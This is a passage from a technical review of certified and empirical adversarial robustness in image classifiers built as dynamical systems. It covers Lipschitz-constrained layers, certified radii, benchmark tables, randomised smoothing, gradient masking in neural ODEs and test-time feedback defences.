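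$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h\,\sigma(Ax_k + Bu + b), \qquad A = -R^\top R - \varepsilon I.$$

The matrix $A$ has only negative eigenvalues. If $h\|A\| < 2$ and the activation function has slopes above 0 and at most 1, every eigenvalue of the layer's Jacobian lies between −1 and 1. According to the stability theorem for tanh, the state converges to a single equilibrium, $-A^{-1}(Bu+b)$, from any starting point. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the main reported benefit was a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than in ordinary residual networks.

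The theorem covers changes to the starting state, but an attacker changes $u$, which moves the equilibrium. With one unit, $A = -0.01$, $B = 1$ and $h = 1$, a small change in $u$ moves the equilibrium 100 times as far. A block of 30 layers stops well before the equilibrium but still amplifies the change about 26 times. Limiting sensitivity to the input would also require a bound on $A^{-1}B$.

### A residual layer that cannot push inputs apart

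A direct approach starts from the distance between two trajectories. If $\Delta$ is the difference between states $x$ and $y$ that follow $dx/dt = f(x)$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\Delta\|^2 = 2\,\Delta^\top\big(f(y) - f(x)\big),$$

so distances never grow if the right-hand side is never positive. The velocity $f(x) = -W^\top\sigma(Wx+b)$ satisfies this for any increasing activation function. The right-hand side becomes $-2(W\Delta)^\top\big(\sigma(Wy+b)-\sigma(Wx+b)\big)$, and in each unit the change in output has the same sign as the change in input. This velocity points straight downhill on a bowl-shaped (convex) function, which is why the equation is called a gradient flow.

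One Euler step gives the residual layer

$$x \mapsto x - h\,W^\top\sigma(Wx+b),$$

with Jacobian $I - hW^\top DW$, where $D$ holds the slopes of the activation function. For ReLU or tanh, these slopes lie between 0 and 1, so the eigenvalues of $W^\top DW$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|^2$. Those of the Jacobian then lie between $1 - h\|W\|^2$ and 1. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its spectral norm is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and this is at most 1 whenever

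$$h \le \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}.$$

If the norm of a layer's Jacobian is at most 1 at every point, the layer is nonexpansive, meaning that two outputs are never farther apart than their inputs. This is because the difference between the outputs equals the difference between the inputs multiplied by the average Jacobian along the line between them. Any stack of such layers is also nonexpansive.

For $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$, the squared norm is 4, so $h$ can be at most 0.5. At $h = 0.5$, with both ReLU units on, the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(-1, 0.875)$. At $h = 0.6$ it is $\mathrm{diag}(-1.4, 0.85)$, and the layer stretches the first direction by 40%. The general bound for residual layers, which adds the constants of the skip path and the update, gives 3 at $h = 0.5$, but the exact value is 1 because the two halves of the update share $W$.

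All units in this layer share one step, which is a weakness. In the example, the second unit could safely take a step of 8, but the first limits the whole layer to 0.5. In 2022, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues built large image classifiers from this layer, with $h$ set to its maximum, and called the layer CPL. In 2023, Araujo, Havens and colleagues introduced SLL, which gives each unit its own step. In the example, those steps would be 0.5 and 8.

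To keep the condition satisfied during training, Ehrhardt and colleagues fix the total time $T$ for a block, estimate $\|W\|$ by power iteration after every weight update, and divide $T$ into enough equal steps to stay within the limit. With $T = 1$, a squared norm of 4 requires two steps and 9 requires five, so larger weights make the network deeper.

Ehrhardt and colleagues compared a nonexpansive network with an unconstrained residual network on Fashion-MNIST, using 30,000 training images and 30 passes through the data. Both reached 88% to 89% accuracy. They then attacked 1,000 test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves an image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds a set length. After 100 steps, the nonexpansive network kept more of its accuracy than the unconstrained one. They expect the nonexpansive network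 to lose more accuracy on unaltered images when the dataset is harder.

The layers were also used to recover a signal from noisy measurements, where exact inversion multiplied the noise by up to 4. A network with a limited Lipschitz constant reconstructed the curved shape of the data, which the classical linear correction could not do at any setting.

### Letting some layers expand

Requiring every layer to be nonexpansive is stricter than necessary, because only the whole network's Lipschitz constant matters. *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks* (Celledoni, Murari and colleagues, 2022) therefore pairs each contracting layer with one that may expand. If the first flow shrinks distances at rate $\mu$ for a time $t$ and the second expands them at rate at most $\ell$ for a time $s$, the pair multiplies distances by at most $e^{\ell s - \mu t}$, so it is nonexpansive if $\ell s \le \mu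 t$.

To guarantee real contraction, they use a leaky ReLU whose slope is 0.5 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, together with orthogonal weight matrices. Then $\mu = 0.5$ and $\ell = 1$, so the expanding flow may run for half as long as the contracting one. For single Euler steps of sizes $h_1$ (contracting) and $h_2$ (expanding), their condition is

$$(1+h_2)\sqrt{1 - h_1 + h_1^2} \le 1.$$

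The published condition allows an expansion of at most $h_2 = 0.155$, at $h_1 = 0.5$, which is stricter than necessary. At $h_1 = 1$, it allows no expansion. Yet with an exactly orthogonal square matrix, the contracting layer then has slopes of 0 and 0.5, so it at least halves every distance, and $h_2$ could be as large as 1.

A small experiment suggests why expansion helps. Celledoni and colleagues trained 100 ten-layer networks with only contracting layers, and 100 that alternated expanding and contracting layers, to classify points in the plane. The contracting networks reached a median accuracy of 97.3% with a total integration time of 19.8, while the alternating networks reached 98.0% with a time of 1.8. The alternating networks achieved about the same accuracy while moving the points much less.

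The main tests used convolutional networks of 12 residual layers, with 32, 64 and then 128 channels, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A ten-step PGD attack altered 1,024 test images with perturbations of length up to 1. The gradient-flow networks were more robust than both an unconstrained residual network and one that averaged the skip path with a norm-limited update, although these two had twice as many parameters as the others. Alternating layers gave a better balance between accuracy on clean and attacked images than contracting layers alone.

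In one version, training could choose the sign of $h_2$, and a negative sign turns the expanding layer into a nonexpansive one. On CIFAR-10, with one of the loss settings, almost all the signs became negative. On CIFAR-100 they stayed positive, so the freedom to expand may matter mainly for harder tasks. A penalty encouraged orthogonality without enforcing it, so the networks were only approximately orthogonal, and some layers had no norm limit. The results are therefore measured accuracies under one fairly weak attack, not guarantees of robustness. Celledoni and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, still did better.

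### From a score gap to a certified radius

To turn a Lipschitz constant into a guarantee for one image, consider the winning score $F_i$ and any other score $F_j$. Their difference is the product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position $i$, −1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$. An input change $\delta$ moves the score vector by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so it changes the difference by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. If the winner leads the runner-up by $m$, the predicted class cannot change within the certified radius

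$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The simpler formula in the first section, $m/(2L)$, allows both scores to move by the full $L\|\delta\|$ at once. The score vector would then have to move by $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$, which is more than the limit of $L\|\delta\|$. With $m = 3$ and $L = 3$, the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.5 instead of 0.71.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is also small. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give the example of a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2. Changing the image by a length of 0.07 can reduce that margin to zero. A network with $L = 1$ certifies a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

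A small constant $L$ doesn't guarantee a large certified radius, because dividing all scores by 100 divides both $L$ and the margin by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged. Designers therefore fix $L = 1$ and train for large margins. One common loss adds a penalty whenever the correct score exceeds the highest other score by less than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius they want to certify.

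The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's answer is both correct and certified at a given radius.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most recent certified networks use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances instead of shrinking them. Some of the standard constructions are numerical solutions of the rotation equation from the start of this section. The exact solution of $dx/dt = Ax$ after one unit of time multiplies the state by $e^A$, which is orthogonal if $A$ is antisymmetric. SOC layers compute this exponential from its first few terms. Another construction is the Cayley transform, which Luo and colleagues write as

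$$\big(I + \tfrac12A\big)\big(I - \tfrac12A\big)^{-1}.$$

It is one step of the implicit midpoint rule, which evaluates the velocity halfway between the old and new states. Unlike Euler's method, the rule preserves the length of a rotating state exactly. These networks apply the rotation separately from the activation function, so they also avoid the growth in the ReLU example.

BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), builds its orthogonal matrices from reflections. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps each matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a small rotation at every training step. To save time, it computes most of these rotations from only three to five terms of the exponential series, so small errors build up during training, as they do over depth with Euler's method. After each pass through the data,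 it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

Each block of LipNeXt rotates the channels, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in four directions, rotates back, applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. LipNeXt has no convolutions, so without the shifts it could not compare neighbouring pixels, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

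Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The proof has a gap, and the theorem fails for kernels as wide as the image. For example, on a ring of four pixels, the kernel $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ preserves every distance. But the theorem holds for kernels up to about half the image's width, including the usual 3-by-3 kernels.

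These results are for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. The networks in the last four rows were also trained on images from a diffusion model, an AI image generator.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| CPL (2022) | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
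| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Cayley, generated images | 68 million | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| SLL, generated images | 83 million | 85.6% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| BRO layers, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
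| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The radii are small. The first, 36/255 (about 0.14), lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values in the image by 0.65 of a level each.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two radii:

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
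|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 0.14 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LiResNet is an earlier residual design that estimates each block's Lipschitz constant and penalises the product of these constants. The gain at radius 1 is large, but at the smaller radius LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that is less than a twentieth of its size but was trained with generated images.

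The certificates also depend on correct arithmetic. Power iteration approaches a matrix's norm from below, so stopping early gives a norm that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. If a designer divides each of 32 layers by an estimate that is 1% too low, the network's constant could be as high as 1.38 instead of 1, and a claimed radius of 0.14 should be 0.10. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that exposed exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the certifier classified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. They recommend methods that bound the norm from above and warn that LipNeXt's low-precision training makes its guarantee depend on rounding throughout the calculation.

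### Compared with smoothing and adversarial training

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier without changing its layers. It adds normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, and the class that wins the most votes becomes the prediction. If the two leading classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ under this noise, the certified radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

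where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. This too is a Lipschitz certificate, as Brau and colleagues explain, because averaging over the noise gives $\Phi^{-1}$ of each class probability a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the original network does.

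Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, though. Sampling gives only a likely range, and certifying a large radius takes many samples. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the radius certified at 99.9% confidence is at most about $2.5\sigma$. Hu and colleagues say certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, which has kept most tests to 1,000 images or fewer. They argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable where security matters. A Lipschitz-constrained network needs only one run per image, and its certificate has no sampling error.

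However, smoothing is well ahead in certified accuracy on ImageNet. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a pretrained diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying the image, and certified 71% of test images at a radius of 0.5. A certificate at 0.5 also covers 0.14, the radius at which the best LipNeXt model certifies 41.2%. Smoothing is the stronger choice on large images if the extra runs and a small chance of error are acceptable.

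Adversarial training gives no certificate, so its results only show that known attacks failed. The best CIFAR-10 result that Brau and colleagues cite is 74% accuracy under attack, from a model trained on 300 million generated images. That benchmark lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to 8/255, so the whole change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. This is 12 times the radius at which LipNeXt reaches 81.7% certified accuracy. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable, and the certificates don't cover most of the changes the benchmark allows.

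### What the constraint costs

Ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet, so certified networks have much lower clean accuracy, especially on ImageNet. Limiting the whole function to a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not itself reduce accuracy, because dividing the scores of any network by its constant $L$ produces a network with constant 1 and the same predictions.

Enforcing the limit on every layer restricts the functions a network can represent. For example, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but each of its two weight matrices has norm $\sqrt2$. Scaling both matrices down to norm 1 gives $|x|/2$, which has half the slope and so half the margin. Adding layers does not help, because a plain stack of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent $|x|$ on the whole real line.

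Designers can respond by using activation functions that don't discard anything, such as sorting pairs of units or taking absolute values, or by using the gradient-flow layer, which computes $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$ when $W = 1$ and $h = 2$. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 on a bounded set. It is unknown whether this extends to functions with several outputs, such as classifiers. Such a theorem also does not establish how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights.

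Training for large certified radii also sacrifices some images to certify others. Two images of different classes that are 0.2 apart, for example, cannot both have a certified radius of 0.14, because some image between them would need two labels. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports that a network designed for robustness reached 85% accuracy but 0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with settings that favour accuracy. A network designed for accuracy reached 71% accuracy and 47% certified accuracy when trained with settings that favour robustness.

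The extra computation need not be a major obstacle. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of such layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions at ImageNet scale. The restriction on architecture is more serious, since standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Modified versions exist, such as those that compute scores from the distance between tokens instead of their product. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider the modified versions more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

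### Dynamics, scale and data

The results above suggest that the choice of construction affects certified accuracy less than the rest of the network and its training do. In the 2021 results, Cayley layers reached a certified accuracy of 61.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14. The same kind of layer reached 77.7% in a newer and larger network, trained with a newer recipe and generated images, a gain of about 16 points. Hu and colleagues list seven ways of limiting the constant under these newer conditions, and their certified accuracies differ by only about 2 points, from 76.4% to 78.3%.

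More data was a large part of this. In 68-million-parameter networks with BRO layers, adding generated images raised certified accuracy by 7.7 points at radius 0.14 and by 12 points at 0.42. Brau and colleagues cite a separate estimate that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points on CIFAR-10, so each further gain of that size needs twice as much new data as the last.

Making a network larger helps mainly when there is enough data. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 by 2.6 points. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a similar size to BRONet, LipNeXt's new design gained 0.6 to 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the radius.

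CPL, the layer that comes most directly from a differential equation, did not stand out. It needed 236 million parameters to certify 64.4% at radius 0.14, while LOT, another orthogonal design of the time, certified 64.3% with 18 million. The analogy between CPL and a dynamical system is also limited. Under the equation $dx/dt = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, a positive number can never fall below zero, but the CPL layer turns a positive $x$ into $-x$ in one step. This fold makes the layer expressive, and it happens because the step is far too large to follow the equation.

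LipNeXt's blocks are not steps of a differential equation, and adding more of them soon helps very little. With the width fixed, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy on the ImageNet subset from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 blocks reached only 26.8%. With the total fixed at a billion parameters, 32 wide blocks reached 30.0% and 128 narrower ones reached 28.9%.

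## Can training penalties or corrections during inference make a network more robust?

The networks in the previous section get their guarantees by limiting every layer, which lowers accuracy and rules out some architectures. One alternative is to add a penalty to the training loss when the network amplifies input changes too much, without limiting each layer. Another is to leave a trained network unchanged and correct its states while it processes an input. These methods rarely come with a proof for the whole network. The evidence for them is mostly that certain attacks failed, so its value depends on how strong those attacks were.

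### Penalising large exponents

Kuehn and Wöhrer trained neural ODEs on the "two moons" dataset, 4,000 points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents. They solved the equation from time 0 to time 10 in Euler steps of 0.1, and a final linear layer turned the end state into a class. One model uses the same velocity function throughout, while the other uses five simpler functions in turn, each for two time units.

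They first trained both models without a penalty and mapped the finite-time Lyapunov exponent over different parts of the depth. As in Storm and colleagues' narrow perceptrons, a ridge of large exponents followed the class boundary. The early dynamics did most of the straightening of the curved boundary between the moons, and the later dynamics mainly moved the two classes farther apart. In the first model, the exponents were also largest over short initial intervals. Stretching was therefore fastest at the start, but most of it did not necessarily happen there. For example, a rate of 0.5 over two time units stretches a change 2.7-fold, while a rate of 0.2 over the remaining eight stretches it a further 5-fold.

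The penalty uses the largest exponent $\lambda(T_1, x_i)$ from time 0 to time $T_1$ at each training point $x_i$. The training loss becomes

$$\text{ordinary loss} + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{\lambda(T_1, x_i),\, \delta\},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\delta = 0.05$ is a threshold. Below the threshold the penalty is constant, so training gains nothing by reducing the exponent further. The strength was 2 for the first model and 20 for the five-stage model.

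Penalising the exponents over the whole depth ($T_1 = 10$) left the classification almost unchanged. In the first model, the exponents fell by nearly the same amount everywhere and the trajectories became shorter, but the final linear layer compensated. For example, halving all the end states and doubling the output weights lowers every exponent by $\ln 2/10 \approx 0.07$ without changing the scores. A network can therefore reduce this penalty without becoming less sensitive to its input.

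Penalising only the early part had more effect. Kuehn and Wöhrer used $T_1 = 2$ for the first model and $T_1 = 6$ for the second, covering three of its five stages. In both models, the band of points with a predicted probability between 40% and 60% became wider, and the ridge faded near the centre of the map. The early penalty also takes less computation. Training has to differentiate the Jacobian with respect to the weights, and the computation this requires grows with the square of $T_1$, so $T_1 = 2$ needs about a twenty-fifth as much as $T_1 = 10$.

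Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude from their maps that the early penalty improves robustness, but they ran no attacks and give no accuracy figures for altered inputs. A wider band of low confidence does not by itself make an attack harder. Suppose one model assigns the probability $1/(1+e^{-5x})$ to a class and another assigns $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The 40–60% band extends 0.08 on either side of the boundary in the first model and 0.41 in the second, but the boundary is at $x = 0$ in both. An attacker who shifts a point from 0.3 to −0.2 makes both models misclassify it, but the first gives the wrong class a probability of 73% and the second only 55%. The benefit is fewer confident mistakes, which is also Kuehn and Wöhrer's stated aim. A user could treat low confidence as a warning.

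The later dynamics can still stretch differences that the early part has kept small, because the penalty does not prevent this. This did not cancel the penalty's effect in the two models, but their states are only two-dimensional. Kuehn and Wöhrer leave images to future work and expect that several of the leading exponents will need to be penalised in higher dimensions.

### When the solver hides the gradient

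Testing a neural ODE's robustness on images requires an attack. The usual attacks, such as PGD from the previous section, use the gradient of the loss to choose each change to the image. If the gradient is misleading, the attack fails even though harmful changes exist close to the original image, and the network can seem more robust than it is. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

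Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, found this problem in their own network. They built a neural ODE called SONet with antisymmetric weights, similar to those of Haber and Ruthotto, and a variant called SOBlock, a residual network in which only the first layer is such an ODE. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, SOBlock correctly classified 92% of clean images and 62% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack, which could change each colour value by up to about 8/255. A 10-layer residual network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, scored 76% and 45%.

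Huang and colleagues then trained SOBlock in a larger network with different numerical solvers. Euler's method and a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method took steps of fixed size. Dormand–Prince, a common default for neural ODEs, computes two estimates of the next state, uses their difference as the error, and adjusts the step size to keep that error within a tolerance.

| Network and solver | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
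|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock, Euler | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock, Runge–Kutta | 92.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock, Dormand–Prince, tolerance 0.1 | 94.2% | 71.2% | 63.2% |
| SOBlock, Dormand–Prince, tolerance 0.001 | 94.3% | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Ordinary neural ODE, Euler | 87.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary neural ODE, Dormand–Prince, tolerance 0.1 | 87.4% | 42.7% | 13.1% |

The antisymmetric weights gave no protection with fixed steps, and the ordinary neural ODE gained some apparent robustness from adaptive steps alone. Huang and colleagues explain that the step sizes depend on the input, so changing the image also changes how the solver computes the answer. With a tolerance of 0.1, the solver crossed the whole interval in two steps. The first step shrank from 0.262 to 0.244 during an attack, and such shifts disturb the gradient.

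Even a tiny numerical disturbance can mislead an attacker who follows the slope. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ from an earlier section stays close to $x$, but its slope is negative at 47% of points, where the attacker will go the wrong way. An attacker who instead compares the values at $x$ and $x + 0.1$ will see that the function rises.

Each solver had its own trained network, so differences in the solver comparison may partly reflect other differences in the weights. A second experiment avoids this problem by applying several attacks to the same networks. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack uses the gap between the scores instead of the usual training loss. SPSA estimates a direction without gradients by comparing the scores of slightly altered images.

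| Network | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 61.6% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| SOBlock | 62.4% | 55.4% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Residual network with TRADES | 45.2% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 66.0% |

SPSA has less information than PGD, so it should be the weaker attack. It was weaker against the adversarially trained network but far stronger against SONet and SOBlock, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

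The stability theorem behind SONet does not justify the design. Its proof shows that the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts at every moment and concludes that the state's norm can never grow. That conclusion does not follow when the Jacobian changes over time. In the two-unit system $dx/dt = \sigma(-z)$, $dz/dt = \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 for negative inputs, the velocity at the state $(1, 1)$ is $(-0.1, 1)$. This increases the norm, and adding a little damping does not prevent it.

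### Penalising expansion at each layer

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, train with a fixed number of equal steps, so their results cannot come from adaptive step sizes. They also penalise the velocity's own Jacobian $J$ in place of the exponent. If every eigenvalue of $J + J^\top$ is below $-\rho$ everywhere, for some $\rho > 0$, any two trajectories approach each other. The penalty adds up

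$$\max\{0,\; \rho + \lambda_{\max}(J + J^\top)\}$$

over the layers and training images, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The paper gives $\rho$ as the rate at which distances shrink, but the condition guarantees only half that rate. For the velocity $-x$, for example, $J + J^\top$ is −2, while distances shrink like $e^{-t}$.

This condition is stronger than requiring trajectories to settle at an equilibrium eventually. Zakwan and colleagues point out that two trajectories can move far apart before they converge, and the network may stop while they are still far apart. The penalty covers only the states that training images pass through, so it encourages contraction near the data but does not guarantee it elsewhere.

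Computing eigenvalues for every image and layer is slow, so they derived a condition on the weights alone. For the velocity $\sigma(Wx+b)$, where the slope of $\sigma$ always lies between $\kappa_1 > 0$ and $\kappa_2$, trajectories approach each other if every row $i$ satisfies

$$-2\kappa_1 W_{ii} > \rho + \kappa_2\sum_{j\neq i}\big(|W_{ij}| + |W_{ji}|\big).$$

Each unit's self-damping must therefore outweigh the combined strength of its connections to other units. In a convolutional layer, $W_{ii}$ is the central entry of a filter that connects a channel to itself, so the penalty can act directly on the filters.

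The condition is hard to satisfy. With two units, slopes between 0.1 and 1, connections of 0.5 in each direction and $\rho = 0.1$, the diagonal entries must be below −5.5. At the steepest slope, Euler steps longer than about a third of a time unit would overshoot and push states apart. An ordinary ReLU can't satisfy the condition because its slope can be 0. Zakwan and colleagues penalise violations of the condition during training, so a trained network might not fully satisfy it.

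On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the penalties raised average accuracy by up to 34% on noisy images and up to 30% on attacked ones, compared with an ordinary neural ODE. However, both datasets are easy. The contraction condition also covers only the ODE block, so layers before and after it can still amplify a change in the input, as the final layer did in Kuehn and Wöhrer's models.

*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) presents an algorithm that adjusts the weights directly during training, searching for the smallest change that satisfies a stability bound. In tests on standard image datasets, the resulting classifiers were less vulnerable to attacks than the same classifiers with ordinary training.

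### Correcting the state during inference

Closed-loop control reacts to the state of a system, as a thermostat does when it measures a room's temperature before turning on the heating. Open-loop control follows a plan fixed in advance. Ordinary training is open-loop in this sense, because the weights stay the same whatever image the network receives. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-Loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) added feedback to trained networks.

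The feedback needs a target, but the correct states for an altered image are unknown. Chen, Li and Zhang assume that the states of normal images at each layer lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. They learn this surface from 5,000 clean training images. In the linear version, they keep the leading principal components of the states, and in the nonlinear version, they train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses and reconstructs a state. In both cases, a function $E_t$ moves a state $x_t$ at layer $t$ to a nearby point on the surface, and the distance moved measures how abnormal the state is.

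The method then chooses a correction $u_t$ for each layer to minimise the total cost

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\|E_t(x_t) - x_t\|^2 + u_t^\top R\,u_t\Big),$$

where $T$ is the number of layers and the matrix $R$ makes large corrections expensive. The cost does not include the correct class, which is unknown during inference. It does include every layer, so an early correction can take account of its effect on later states.

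Chen, Li and Zhang use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that the best corrections must satisfy for one input. An exact solution by dynamic programming would require a table over all possible states, which is impossible when a state has thousands of components. Their algorithm starts with all corrections at zero and runs the network forward to compute the objective. A backward pass then computes how each correction affects the objective, and the algorithm adjusts them all and repeats. The procedure resembles training, but it adjusts the corrections instead of the weights and starts again for every new image.

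For linear networks whose layers preserve distances, they worked out the effect exactly. Split the input change into a part $z_\parallel$ along the surface and a part $z_\perp$ perpendicular to it. If $c$ is the cost of control, choosing the best correction at each layer in turn leaves a squared error after $t$ layers of

$$\left(\frac{c}{1+c}\right)^{2t}\|z_\perp\|^2 + \|z_\parallel\|^2.$$

With $c = 1$, every layer halves the part of a change perpendicular to the surface and leaves the part along it unchanged. A change with components of 0.4 perpendicular to the surface and 0.3 along it therefore shrinks from length 0.5 to about 0.304 after three layers. The method relies on attacks pushing states off the surface, so it doesn't defend against an attacker who moves an image along the surface toward another class.

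The main tests used a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each colour value by 2, 4 or 8 of its 255 levels.

| Attack | No control | Linear surface | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 89% |
| PGD, 2 levels | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| PGD, 4 levels | 0% | 31% | 19% |
| PGD, 8 levels | 0% | 11% | 2% |
| CW, 2 levels | 8% | 75% | 79% |
| CW, 8 levels | 0% | 76% | 79% |

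On CIFAR-100, the linear version raised accuracy under the weakest PGD attack from 0% to 17% but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 60%. Gains were smaller when control was added to a CIFAR-10 network that already had adversarial training. For example, accuracy under the strongest PGD attack rose from 40% to 46%.

The CW rows should have raised suspicion because accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly as the attack's limit increased. An attacker who may change colour values by 8 levels can do everything that an attacker limited to 2 levels can, so a good attack should lower accuracy as the limit rises. The likely reason is that the attack looks for the smallest change that fools the uncontrolled network, and a small correction is enough to undo such a change.

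Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested the method with attacks that take the corrections into account. No trained models were available, so they trained their own network and searched for the settings that the original paper left out. Against attacks limited to 2 levels and aimed at the uncontrolled network, their version reached 34.5% accuracy, less than the 50% that Chen, Li and Zhang reported.

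Their adaptive attack lets the defence compute its corrections, treats them as constants and takes the gradient of the final forward pass. This gradient is approximate because the corrections depend on the image, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 9.5% with the same 20-step PGD and to 5.6% with a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes. Chen, Li and Zhang had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to drive the corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues reply that the defence can also fail when the corrections are not zero.

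Correcting a network during inference also takes a lot of computation. In Croce and colleagues' version, each prediction needed five forward and four backward passes, and inference took 59 times as long as in the uncontrolled network. They tested nine defences that optimise something during inference. None was much better than a good fixed network, and four weakened networks that were already robust.

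### Flowing toward an equilibrium

One of those four was SODEF, a neural ODE with Lyapunov-stable equilibria. Such defences rely on a stable equilibrium attracting every state in a surrounding region, called its region of attraction. If a clean image and its altered version start in the same region, and the equation runs for long enough, both end up at nearly the same point and get the same label.

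For example, the equation $dx/dt = x - x^3$ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1, and the point 0 divides their regions of attraction. By time 5, states that start at 0.5 and 0.7 are less than 0.0001 apart, while states that start at 0.1 and −0.1 are 2.0 apart, because the dynamics pull states of the same class together and push the two classes apart. Robustness therefore depends on where the dividing point lies. The equation $dx/dt = -(x+1)(x-0.9)(x-1)$ also has stable equilibria at 1 and −1, but its dividing point is at 0.9, so a shift of just over 0.1 moves a state from 1 into the other region, however stable the equilibrium is.

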